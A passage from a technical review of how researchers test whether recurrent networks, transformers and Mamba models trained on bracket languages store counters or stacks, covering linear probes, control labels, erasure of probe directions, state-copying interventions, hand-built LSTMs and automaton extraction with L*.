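| `(5 - ((2 - 3)` | -1 | 0, 5 | 6 | +, - |
| `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7` | 6 | 0, 5 | -1 | +, - |
| `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)` | -1 | 0 | -1 | + |
| `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))` | -1 | none | -1 | none |

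After the 3, a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold -1, and one that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of these values and another for the mode of the cumulative strategy. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative total and 0.52 with the recursive result. The probe for the mode was at least 98% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

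A network that kept only a running total would also correlate somewhat with the recursive result, because the two strategies hold the same value at several steps, including the last one. The correlation of 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network was partly following the recursive strategy.

The match with the cumulative strategy was not perfect either. The probes did very well on left-branching expressions such as `(((8 - 5) - 7) - 2)` but poorly on right-branching ones such as `(8 - (5 - (7 - 2)))`. The left-branching example has the same value without its inner brackets, so a network could keep the right total without tracking brackets. In the right-branching example, the brackets matter because they make the sign of each number depend on all the minus signs before it. The probes' predictions also changed gradually where the true total jumps, and Hupkes and colleagues suggest that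 the GRU combines information more smoothly than their symbolic procedure does.

The result is good evidence against a stack of intermediate results, but it does not rule out every kind of stack. A network using the cumulative strategy has to save its modes in order, and a list of modes such as +, -, - is the same kind of information as the types of the open brackets in Dyck-2. Hupkes and colleagues probed for the current mode but not for the saved ones.

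### Why a readable depth is not a stack

Depth is the most common target for probes of bracket networks, and it is the one most likely to mislead. For two bracket types, it equals

$$
\text{depth} = N_{(} + N_{[} - N_{)} - N_{]},
$$

where each N is the number of times that symbol has occurred so far. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute the depth from any activations that contain the four counts. The network does not need to have matched a single bracket with its partner. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points this out and confirmed the formula at 17,844 positions in generated strings without finding an exception.

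A stack also makes the depth readable, so a depth probe succeeds on all of the following memories:

| What the network stores | Depth | Type of the bracket exposed when the top one closes |
|---|---|---|
| one depth counter | readable | not readable |
| depth and the latest opening bracket | readable | not readable |
| one counter per bracket type | readable | readable only when one type is left open |
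| a stack | readable | readable |

To separate these cases, the researcher has to probe for something that a stack contains and counters do not, because predicting the depth more accurately does not help.

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, then probed the final activations for the depth after each symbol. They described Shuffle-k as k separate stacks, one for each bracket type, and trained a probe for each. Accuracy was high, even for linear probes, and they concluded that the models learn "stack-like representations".

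All four are counter languages. Each stack holds only one kind of symbol, so its height is all the information it contains. Tiwari and colleagues say that the stack depths can be understood as counter values, and they describe their finding as evidence of counter variables. They also state that probes cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect. Their results support the claim that the transformers kept track of each depth, but they are not evidence of the kind of stack needed for Dyck-2, because a network trained on these languages never has to remember the order of different brackets.

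Tiwari and colleagues checked their method on a transformer they had compiled from a known program for Dyck-1, and the probes recovered the depth there too. The program labels each prefix as balanced, legal but unfinished, or illegal. A counter with a flag for illegal strings is enough for this, so the check shows that the probes can detect depth but doesn't show whether they can detect a stack.

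### Probing the bracket that a pop exposes

Jiang designed a sharper test for Dyck-2. The target is the type of bracket left on top of the stack after another bracket closes. After `([]`, for example, the exposed bracket is `(`. Jiang scored only positions where the exposed bracket had opened at least eight symbols earlier, so that remembering the last few symbols would not be enough.

Simple baselines show how much of the answer is available without a stack. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe that received only the current symbol scored 0.496, and one that received only the position scored 0.499. A probe that received only the number of times each symbol had occurred scored 0.755. These counts determine the answer when all the open brackets are of one type, and when most are of one type, that type is more likely to be at the top of the stack. A probe could therefore identify the top of the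 stack about three times out of four in a network that had only two counters.

To remove this shortcut, Jiang built a second test set from strings that matched in all their counts and in their last four symbols. Such a pair might look like this:

| String | Round brackets opened and closed | Square brackets opened and closed | Last four symbols | Exposed bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[(()()()()` | 5 and 4 | 1 and 0 | `()()` | `(` |
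| `([()()()()` | 5 and 4 | 1 and 0 | `()()` | `[` |

On the matched set, counts and recent symbols give no information about the answer, and the baselines that used them scored exactly 0.500.

Jiang then compared networks that had read the same kind of strings but had learned to predict different things. Some predicted the type of the exposed bracket. Others predicted the exact depth, or a version of the depth with only two values, which made the number of possible answers the same as for the bracket type. All had four layers. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the exposed bracket on the matched set, averaged over four random seeds:

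| Trained to predict | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exposed bracket | transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| exposed bracket | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| exact depth | transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| two-valued depth | transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
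| two-valued depth | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

The third layer gives the most useful comparison, because the fourth feeds the output directly and the exposed bracket must be readable there in any network trained to name it. In the third layer, the probes scored 0.961 and 0.804 on the networks trained on contents, but at most 0.560 on those trained on depth. In Jiang's main experiments, depth was perfectly readable from the third layer of transformers and Mamba models trained to predict it. Depth can therefore be perfectly readable when almost no information about what is on the stack is.

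A small neural network probe gave much the same results as the linear probe, so the depth-trained networks were not simply storing the bracket in a form that linear probes miss. Jiang also trained networks to predict the next legal closing bracket at every position with an open bracket, instead of only at the positions scored in the test. This made the exposed bracket easier to read, with third-layer probe accuracies of 1.000 for the transformer and 0.855 for Mamba.

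The contrast did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters. A gap appeared in early runs but vanished when Jiang compared models at the same accuracy on their own tasks, so Jiang limits the claim to the four-layer models. A network trained on a coarse target may also keep finer details. In another of Jiang's experiments, networks learned to sort four bracket types into two groups, but probes still recovered the exact type up to 59% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

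This contents test used transformers and Mamba, not LSTMs. Jiang trained LSTMs to predict depth, and linear probes read depth almost perfectly from their second layer, but that result does not show whether the LSTMs also stored bracket types. The test would be easy to apply to an LSTM. It should include the cell state, because Jiang's probes read each layer's output, where a bracket below the top of the stack might not appear.

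The closest existing evidence for LSTMs comes from Sennhauser and Berwick, whose network retained the types of open brackets much better than those of closed ones. A network that only remembered recent symbols would retain both equally well, so the difference is evidence about stack contents. But they did not match their strings on counts. Their probe for earlier symbols was an LSTM, which can do much more computation than a linear probe. Their depth probe had only a single layer, which may partly explain the poor depth estimates.

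A stricter test would decode every open bracket instead of just the top one. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) does this for a different recurrent design on Dyck-(30,5), with a separate linear probe for each position counted from the top of the stack. It trains the probes on strings of 10 to 40 symbols and tests them on strings of 2,560. If a probe still works at that length, the network has encoded its stack contents the same way throughout, which accuracy on short strings cannot show.

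### Control labels

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

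| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

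*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks do not resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes, so the best way to do the control task is to memorise each word's label. The problem is worse for brackets because Dyck-2 has only four symbols. Any probe that can identify the current symbol, however simple, would score 100% on the control task by learning four random labels.

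Jiang used a control better suited to brackets, swapping whole sequences of depth labels between strings. A probe trained on the swapped labels scored about 24%, the same as guessing from position in the string, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%. This shows that the depth probes did not rely on position or memorised strings.

Tiwari and colleagues also used random labels in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026). The selectivities they list for some of their linear probes rose from 48.8 points for Dyck-1 to 68.7 for Shuffle-2, 83.6 for Shuffle-4 and 85.8 for Shuffle-6. They attribute the higher accuracy on languages with more bracket types to each depth changing less often.

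The random labels may also have inflated the selectivity, because they were probably spread more evenly than the real depths. A selectivity of 85.8 means that the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time. A string of up to 50 symbols with six bracket types has only about four pairs of each type on average, so small depths are very common. If the random labels had followed the same distribution as the real depths, a probe that always gave the most common label would almost certainly have scored above 14.2%.

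Control labels cannot reveal whether a probe's target distinguishes a stack from a counter. Depth passes Jiang's control because it is present in the activations, but it would pass just as easily if the network used a counter instead of a stack. A convincing test of stack contents therefore needs both strings matched on their counts, to rule out a counter, and random labels, to detect a probe that is too powerful.

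### Codes that a linear probe misses

A failed probe can be misleading too. Consider the packed number described earlier, which holds a whole stack in one cell. With two open brackets, its values in increasing order are:

| Stack | Value | Older bracket |
|---|---|---|
| `((` | 0.3125 | round |
| `[(` | 0.4375 | square |
| `([` | 0.8125 | round |
| `[[` | 0.9375 | square |

A linear probe on this cell applies a single threshold to its value, which is enough to identify the type of the top bracket. The type of the older bracket alternates as the value rises, so the best threshold identifies it correctly for only three of the four stacks. With three open brackets, the best threshold identifies the oldest one correctly for five of the eight stacks. Accuracy on the oldest bracket falls towards chance as the stack grows, although the cell encodes the whole stack.

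Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in trained GRUs. The networks read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then had to repeat them in order. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, each symbol had its own direction in the hidden state, and its position in the sequence determined how strongly the network added it. In a simplified version with a factor of 0.4, the sequence a, b, c becomes

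$$
h = a + 0.4\,b + 0.16\,c.
$$

The largest term is a, so the network outputs a first. That output becomes its next input, so the network can subtract it, which leaves b as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

They tried several probes on the final hidden state, before the network had begun its output:

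| Probe | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| neural network that predicts all symbols at once | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| GRU that does not receive its own outputs | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| GRU that receives its own outputs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| probe that finds the largest term, subtracts it and repeats | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The 64-unit networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the symbols that the linear probe could not recover. The probe's score of 0.01 is below the roughly 3% expected from guessing a single symbol, so these scores must be for complete sequences. A linear probe might still have read the largest term.

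The ordinary neural network did almost as badly as the linear probe. Extra power helped only when the probe also removed each symbol before looking for the next. But this peeling probe was also perfect on the 1,024-unit networks, where a linear probe worked too and interventions found a separate part of the hidden state for each position. Its success therefore does not show that a network stores order by magnitude unless the linear probe also fails.

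The gates provided further evidence. In the 64-unit network, the gates that control writing closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each symbol was stored more weakly than the one before. In the 1,024-unit network, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, and each group of units kept the symbol it held at that moment.

Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs because they have a single state to change, while an LSTM has two. They suspect that LSTMs can learn the same code but did not test them. A stack would need the newest symbol, instead of the oldest, to have the largest magnitude, and they note that this kind of code also suits reading in reverse order. Bracket strings also provide the feedback that peeling requires, because each closing bracket identifies what to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs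 as input, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences, so the feedback seems to have made the magnitude code possible.

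## Testing a reading by changing the state

A probe or a trace can show that a quantity is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one cell of an LSTM counts brackets perfectly, but every weight applied to the cell's hidden value is zero. The trace would show an accurate count, yet the network would behave the same without the cell. To find out whether the network uses a quantity, a researcher has to change it and see what the network does next.

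Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how closely a probe's accuracy in detecting a property matches the model's use of that property. They trained linear probes for six grammatical and other properties of words in BERT, a transformer language model, then erased each property and measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much the predictions worsened. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy after this information was erased.

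### Four ways to change a state

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ablating a unit | sets one cell or hidden value to zero | whether behaviour depends on that unit |
| removing a probe's direction | subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights | whether behaviour depends on that direction |
| erasing a subspace | removes directions until no linear probe can predict the quantity | whether the network can manage without any linearly readable copy |
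| copying a state | replaces part of the state in one string with the same part from another | whether that part is enough to change behaviour as predicted |

Ablation worked well for the number units of Lakretz and colleagues, in which a value near zero meant that nothing was stored. Ablating a counter is harder to interpret because zero is itself a count. If a researcher sets a depth counter from 3 to zero, the network now has a false depth and should predict that the string may end. That specific error is better evidence of a depth counter than a general fall in accuracy.

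The result also depends on which value the researcher sets to zero. Zeroing only the hidden value at one step leaves the count in the cell state, and it reappears at the next step. If the cell is set to zero, the count is lost and every later value is too low by the same amount.

### Removing one direction

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about what the removal of a probe's direction can show. Both use the same operation. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation vector, the new vector is

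$$
h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,
$$

which has no component along w.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on Shuffle-k until they made no errors on validation strings. He then trained a linear probe for the depth of each bracket type, took the main direction from the probe's weights and removed it from the final activations. The share of strings with every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary, and that the sharp drop suggests the model has no other encodings that could make up for the loss.

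Under this scoring, a string counts as wrong if one prediction in it is wrong, so the collapse looks more severe than it is. Accuracy per position fell much less.

Unlike Singh, Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after removing the original probe's direction, and the new probe recovered the quantity. In a transformer trained to predict depth in Dyck-2, both probes scored 1.000. Jiang repeated the check on five kinds of network and three tasks, with four random seeds each. In 58 of the 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On Dyck-2, the same removal reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, so a removal can seriously harm performance without removing the information.

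Jiang explains this with an example that has only two coordinates. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y from the second coordinate. What happens to the network depends on which copy its later layers use:

| Later layers read | Effect on the task | Tempting conclusion | Is y still there? |
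|---|---|---|---|
| the first coordinate | accuracy collapses | the network needs y | yes |
| the second coordinate | no change | the network does not use y | yes |

Neither conclusion follows, because y was available throughout. If the probe had weighted both coordinates equally, removing its direction would have left (0, 0) and erased y completely. But a probe is trained only to predict well, so its direction need not line up with every copy of y.

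Jiang compared the probe's direction with random directions that carried a similar amount of variation. Changing the state along the random directions did almost no damage. This shows that the probe's direction matters more than the random ones, but not that this direction holds the only copy of the information.

Singh's result therefore supports the narrower claim that the output layer depends on the direction he removed. He passed the altered activations straight to this layer, which computes a single weighted sum for each bracket type and cannot switch to another copy of the information. To solve the task, the layer must determine whether each type has an open bracket, so it has to read something closely related to depth. The collapse is not evidence for a stack in particular, since counters are enough for Shuffle-k.

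The amount of damage done by removing a direction does not distinguish counters from stacks either. In the networks from his matched-string test, Jiang removed single directions found by probes trained on either the contents of the stack or its size. Removing some directions from each group did heavy damage, and there was no consistent difference between the groups.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

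The obvious remedy is to keep removing directions. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the quantity.
2. Remove the probe's direction, or directions, from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than guessing.

The removed directions span a subspace. In a method they call amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erase such a subspace while the network runs and measure how its behaviour changes.

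Erasing many directions damages a network whatever they contain, so the effect has to be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase the grammatical relations between words, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the damage had nothing to do with grammar. The comparison is much more informative for parts of speech, which took 264 directions to erase, because accuracy fell to 62% after the erasure but only to 90% after random removal.

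As a second control, they gave the erased property back to the model as a separate input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97% with parts of speech restored, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else of importance, but it reached only 74% with grammatical relations restored.

Jiang applied the same method to networks trained to predict depth in Dyck-2. Each had four layers with 128 values per position. The table gives the relative drop, the share of its above-chance accuracy that each network lost. The last column gives the accuracy of a new probe after Jiang removed 100 directions. Guessing would score about 0.09.

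| Network | Drop, 32 probe directions | Drop, 32 random directions | New probe after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The gap between removing the probe's directions and removing random ones is smallest for the LSTM. Its figures also vary widely across the four seeds, with standard deviations of 0.13 for the probe's directions and 0.22 for random ones, so the ranges overlap. Jiang therefore makes a weaker claim for the LSTM and the GRU than for the other networks.

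The erasure was also incomplete. With 100 of the 128 directions removed, a new probe still identified the correct depth 42% of the time. By then the LSTM had lost 0.86 of its accuracy above chance, but it also lost 0.63 under random removal on that scale. The experiment therefore never produced the LSTM it was meant to test, one with no linearly readable depth.

Jiang's result is also limited by where he intervened. He changed the vector that each layer passes up to the next, because all five kinds of network have one. He did not change the LSTM's cell state, so a count stored there would have continued from symbol to symbol as before. A later layer might also have counted the brackets again from whatever information about the input still reached it. The result is modest evidence that the LSTM's upper layers use depth information from below, but little evidence about how its cells store that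 information.

A large drop in accuracy after removing directions from the state does not prove that all the information is gone. Jiang's LSTMs trained on parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd, lost 0.97 of their accuracy above chance when 100 directions were removed, and none when random directions were removed. Yet a new probe could still read the parity 86% of the time. In one Mamba network, by contrast, removing 23 directions made parity unreadable to a linear probe at one layer, but the network still solved the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that unchanged performance does not show that information is unused, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

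More precise erasure might give a clearer answer for LSTMs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two replacements for the iterative procedure. One, mean projection, removes the directions along which the classes' average activations differ. Jiang's task has eleven possible depths, and their eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than one that ignores the activations. Removing ten random directions should also do far less damage than removing 32, which would make the comparison easier to interpret.

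If a stack is packed into a single cell, no linear method can erase the type of an older bracket without also erasing the top bracket, because the only direction to remove is the cell itself. The researcher then could not tell which loss caused the errors.

### Copying a state from one string into another

Copying avoids some of these problems because it replaces a stored value with another instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on a source string and saves part of its state, then runs it on a second string, overwrites the same part of the state with the saved values and lets the network continue. A reading of the cells predicts exactly how the network's behaviour should change.

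In a hypothetical example, a network with the slot stack described earlier has read `[(`, so slot 1 holds a square bracket and slot 2 a round one. The researcher copies cell-state values from a run on the source string `([`. After each copy, the researcher recomputes the hidden state from the new cell state and the existing output gate.

| Copied from the `([` run | Stack now held | Next closing bracket | The one after |
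|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `[(` | `)` | `]` |
| slot 1 only | `((` | `)` | `)` |
| slot 2 only | `[[` | `]` | `]` |
| the whole cell state | `([` | `]` | `)` |

A network that only counts holds the same values after both prefixes, so no row should show a change. In a network with a stack, copying the whole cell state should switch the next closing bracket from `)` to `]`.

However, a pure counter would fail on one of the two prefixes, so if the network handles both correctly, we can rule out a pure counter without intervening. Copying the complete state is also a weak test of other explanations. A one-layer LSTM carries information about earlier symbols only in its cell state and hidden state, so copying both must reproduce the behaviour of the source run, whatever the network stores.

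The rows for single slots are the most informative because they can rule out a network that only counts the open brackets of each type and remembers the latest one. Such a network can answer correctly after both `([` and `[(`. But it counts one open bracket of each type in both runs, so copying cells from one run to the other could not make it close two round brackets in a row. If copying a few cells does produce that result, those cells hold the type of the older bracket separately from that of the newer one.

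The hidden state also matters in this test, because the gates in Hewitt and colleagues' construction read it instead of the cell state. If the researcher copied the whole cell state but kept the old hidden state, the network would still predict `)` next, then close slot 2 and find a round bracket below it. Both predictions would be the same as after copying slot 1 alone, so the researcher might draw the wrong conclusion about which cells matter.

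### Copying counts in trained LSTMs

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) copied counts between strings in trained networks. Their LSTMs and GRUs read 1 to 20 items followed by a marker, then had to produce one response symbol per item. A copy succeeded if the network then produced exactly as many responses as the copied count required.

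In one LSTM, the traces of two units followed the count closely. Someone relying on the plots alone would have taken these units for the counter. But copying both units' values transferred the count only 39.9% of the time, and the failures showed no regular pattern, such as being off by one. If the copied values were hidden values, the cells would have kept the old count, which could explain part of the failure.

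Grant and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method learns which mixture of activations to copy, so the cells don't have to be chosen in advance. It trains on pairs of strings, and the right answer for each pair is what a symbolic program does after the same swap. For LSTMs, Grant and colleagues searched the hidden state and cell state together. A single learned direction in the same network transferred the count 82.6% of the time.

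So the network stored and used the count, but spread it more widely than the traces suggested. In the GRUs that Grant and colleagues examined most closely, such copies became gradually less successful with larger counts and with larger differences between the two counts. This suggests that the GRUs represented counts as values on a continuous scale instead of as separate symbols.

A successful copy does not identify a unique program. One candidate program had a single count that rises and then falls, and another had two counts that both rise until they match. With a flexible enough search, Grant and colleagues could control GRUs more than 95% of the time through the variables of either program. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a method that can mix directions can find both programs' variables in the same activations.

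### Copies that work for the wrong reason

A learned direction can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a network with three hidden units that simply repeats its input x:

$$
h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.
$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the current input is 1 and a researcher copies from a run with input 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the copy left the third unit unchanged. Along the copied direction, the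 two runs differ only because of the first unit, and copying that difference makes the second unit nonzero, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. Copying one learned direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but copying all the activations there slightly increased the preference. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. They recommend this comparison as a test for the illusion.

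Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third unit in the small example also fails the test, although it plainly carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights cancel leaves only a fifth of the effect. They also note that the GPT-2 copy changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Their objection to the test is sound, but it does not restore the inference that Makelov and colleagues attacked. In the small example, a copy along the mixed direction succeeds even though the second unit is inactive whenever the network runs normally.

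The same problem could arise in LSTMs. A cell whose output gate is closed varies with the string but cannot affect the next prediction, and a slot for depth 3 stays at zero on every string of depth 2. A search over mixtures of cells could combine the two.

### States the network never reaches

The second unit in that example became active only because the copy created a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. Suppose a network's states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three widely used kinds of intervention produce such states. Some were harmless because the difference did not affect later layers, but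 others can trigger behaviour that the network never shows without intervention.

In the slot stack, for example, copying slot 3 from a run on `(([` into a run that has read only `(` leaves slots 1 and 3 full and slot 2 empty. Both full slots then appear in the hidden state as the top, so a single closing bracket clears them both. The copying causes this error, so it is not evidence that the network cannot keep two brackets apart.

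Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They added pathways to four language models, all inactive on every normal prompt in the test, then ran 1.4 million interventions. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successes depended on them. Measuring the distance from an altered state to the nearest natural state did not reveal the false successes. On a task with "he" and "she", this measure did worse than guessing in every model. Learned directions were especially likely to work through the pathways, which accounted for 81–100% of their successes on that task when the pathways drove individual units beyond their normal range.

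Those figures describe models that Liu and Chen had deliberately altered. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one restricted kind of search had a rate of about 30% on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen's check is also unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range but their combination is unnatural.

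Small artificial languages allow a more direct check. In the illustration above, copying slot 1 should leave the network with the stack `((`. The researcher can run the network on `((` to get the natural state, compare it with the copied state cell by cell, and then compare the predictions from both states on the same continuation. If the states match and lead to the same predictions, a hidden pathway is an unlikely explanation.

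### LSTMs with a known mechanism

All these methods would be easier to trust if researchers had first tried them on networks whose workings they knew. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs by hand for this purpose. One counts letters to determine whether a string has more a's than b's. Two others check whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it; one uses counters and the other a finite automaton. The fourth uses a stack to predict the next closing bracket.

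The stack network stores the top bracket in a fixed cell, unlike the slot construction, in which the top moves. For a stack of up to four brackets it has nine cells. After `([(()`, which leaves `([(` open, they hold

| Older brackets | Top | Height | Empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, -1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

where 1 stands for a round bracket and -1 for a square one. When a bracket closes, the network has to move the newest of the older brackets to the top. It does this with a weighted sum in which each position counts twice as much as the one below, so the newest bracket always outweighs the rest.

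Hao used the four networks to test five attribution methods, which score how much each input symbol contributed to an answer. On the bracket task, the last open bracket should receive the highest score. The three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero, because the network's candidates are saturated, so small changes in the input have no effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, highlighted the last open bracket. Occlusion, which deletes one symbol at a time, did so only sometimes.

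Saturation also blanked out relevance propagation on the counting network. Hao varied how firmly the gates were held open and recorded how often the method gave no score at all to prefixes with equal numbers of a's and b's:

| Input to each gate | Network's accuracy | Blank results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.8% |

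The better the network counted, the less the method showed. For LSTM counters this is an awkward result, since exact counting needs saturated gates.

The two networks for letter pairs give identical answers, but the methods gave very different results on them. Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol until no listed pair remained. Choosing the best possible symbols would delete 42.7% of the string on average, and choosing at random would delete 96.1%. Integrated gradients, one of the gradient methods, required deleting 47.5% for the network with counters and 94.9% for the one with an automaton. A researcher who did not already know the mechanism could not have told which result to believe.

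Hao used these networks to test explanations of inputs, but they would also suit tests that change the state. In the stack network above, changing the first cell from 1 to -1 should alter the third closing bracket but not the first two. A copying or erasure method that cannot recover this effect in a nine-cell network is unlikely to be reliable on a trained network.

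## Comparing the network with extracted automata

Hao knew how each test network worked because he had built it. For a trained network, researchers can extract an automaton by clustering the network's states or by querying the network with strings. They can then compare the automaton with the machines that a counter or a stack would produce.

### Grouping states into clusters

The older approach treats nearby state vectors as one state. The researcher divides the space of possible vectors into regions, runs the network from its starting state, and records which region each symbol leads to. In an overview talk, Weiss (2021) traces this approach back to the early 1990s. Omlin and Giles cut the range of every unit into equal intervals, while others ran a clustering algorithm such as k-means on states collected from the training strings.

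Clustering can make an extracted automaton miscount even when the network counts correctly. Suppose one cell holds the depth, and the clustering gives depths 0, 1 and 2 a region each but puts all greater depths in a fourth. On a closing bracket, the automaton should move from the fourth region to depth 2 if the depth is 3, and otherwise stay where it is. A deterministic automaton can have only one of these transitions. If it has the first, it counts `(((()))` as 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and accepts the string, although one bracket is still open.

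Clustering hidden states alone makes it more likely that different depths will be merged into one automaton state, since tanh maps depths 3 and 4 to almost the same value. The clustering should therefore include the cell state.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tested two ways of grouping network states on GRUs and LSTMs. The first cuts each unit's range in half, which gives 2⁵⁰ regions for 50 units, and the extraction did not finish in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. The second used k-means with up to 100 clusters. For networks trained on brackets, the resulting automata resembled the right language only to about nesting depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

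### Querying the network with L*

Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite automaton through queries. A membership query is a request to determine whether a given string is in the language, which the network does by accepting or rejecting it. An equivalence query is a request to confirm that a proposed automaton is correct or to supply a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

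Suppose the network recognises Dyck-1. L* first finds that the network accepts the empty string and `()` but rejects `(`, `)` and `((`. An automaton with two states is enough to reproduce these results. Either bracket moves it from the accepting state to the rejecting state. From there, `(` keeps it in the rejecting state and `)` returns it to the accepting state.

This automaton accepts `))`, which the network rejects, so `))` is a counterexample. It shows that `(` and `)` must lead to different states, although the network rejects both, because adding `)` completes only the first. L* therefore adds "followed by `)`" as a test and proposes a three-state automaton that accepts balanced strings of depth at most 1. The next counterexample is `(())`, which adds the test "followed by `))`". The table now looks like this:

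| String so far | Followed by nothing | Followed by `)` | Followed by `))` | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject | nothing open |
| `(` | reject | accept | reject | one open |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept | two open |
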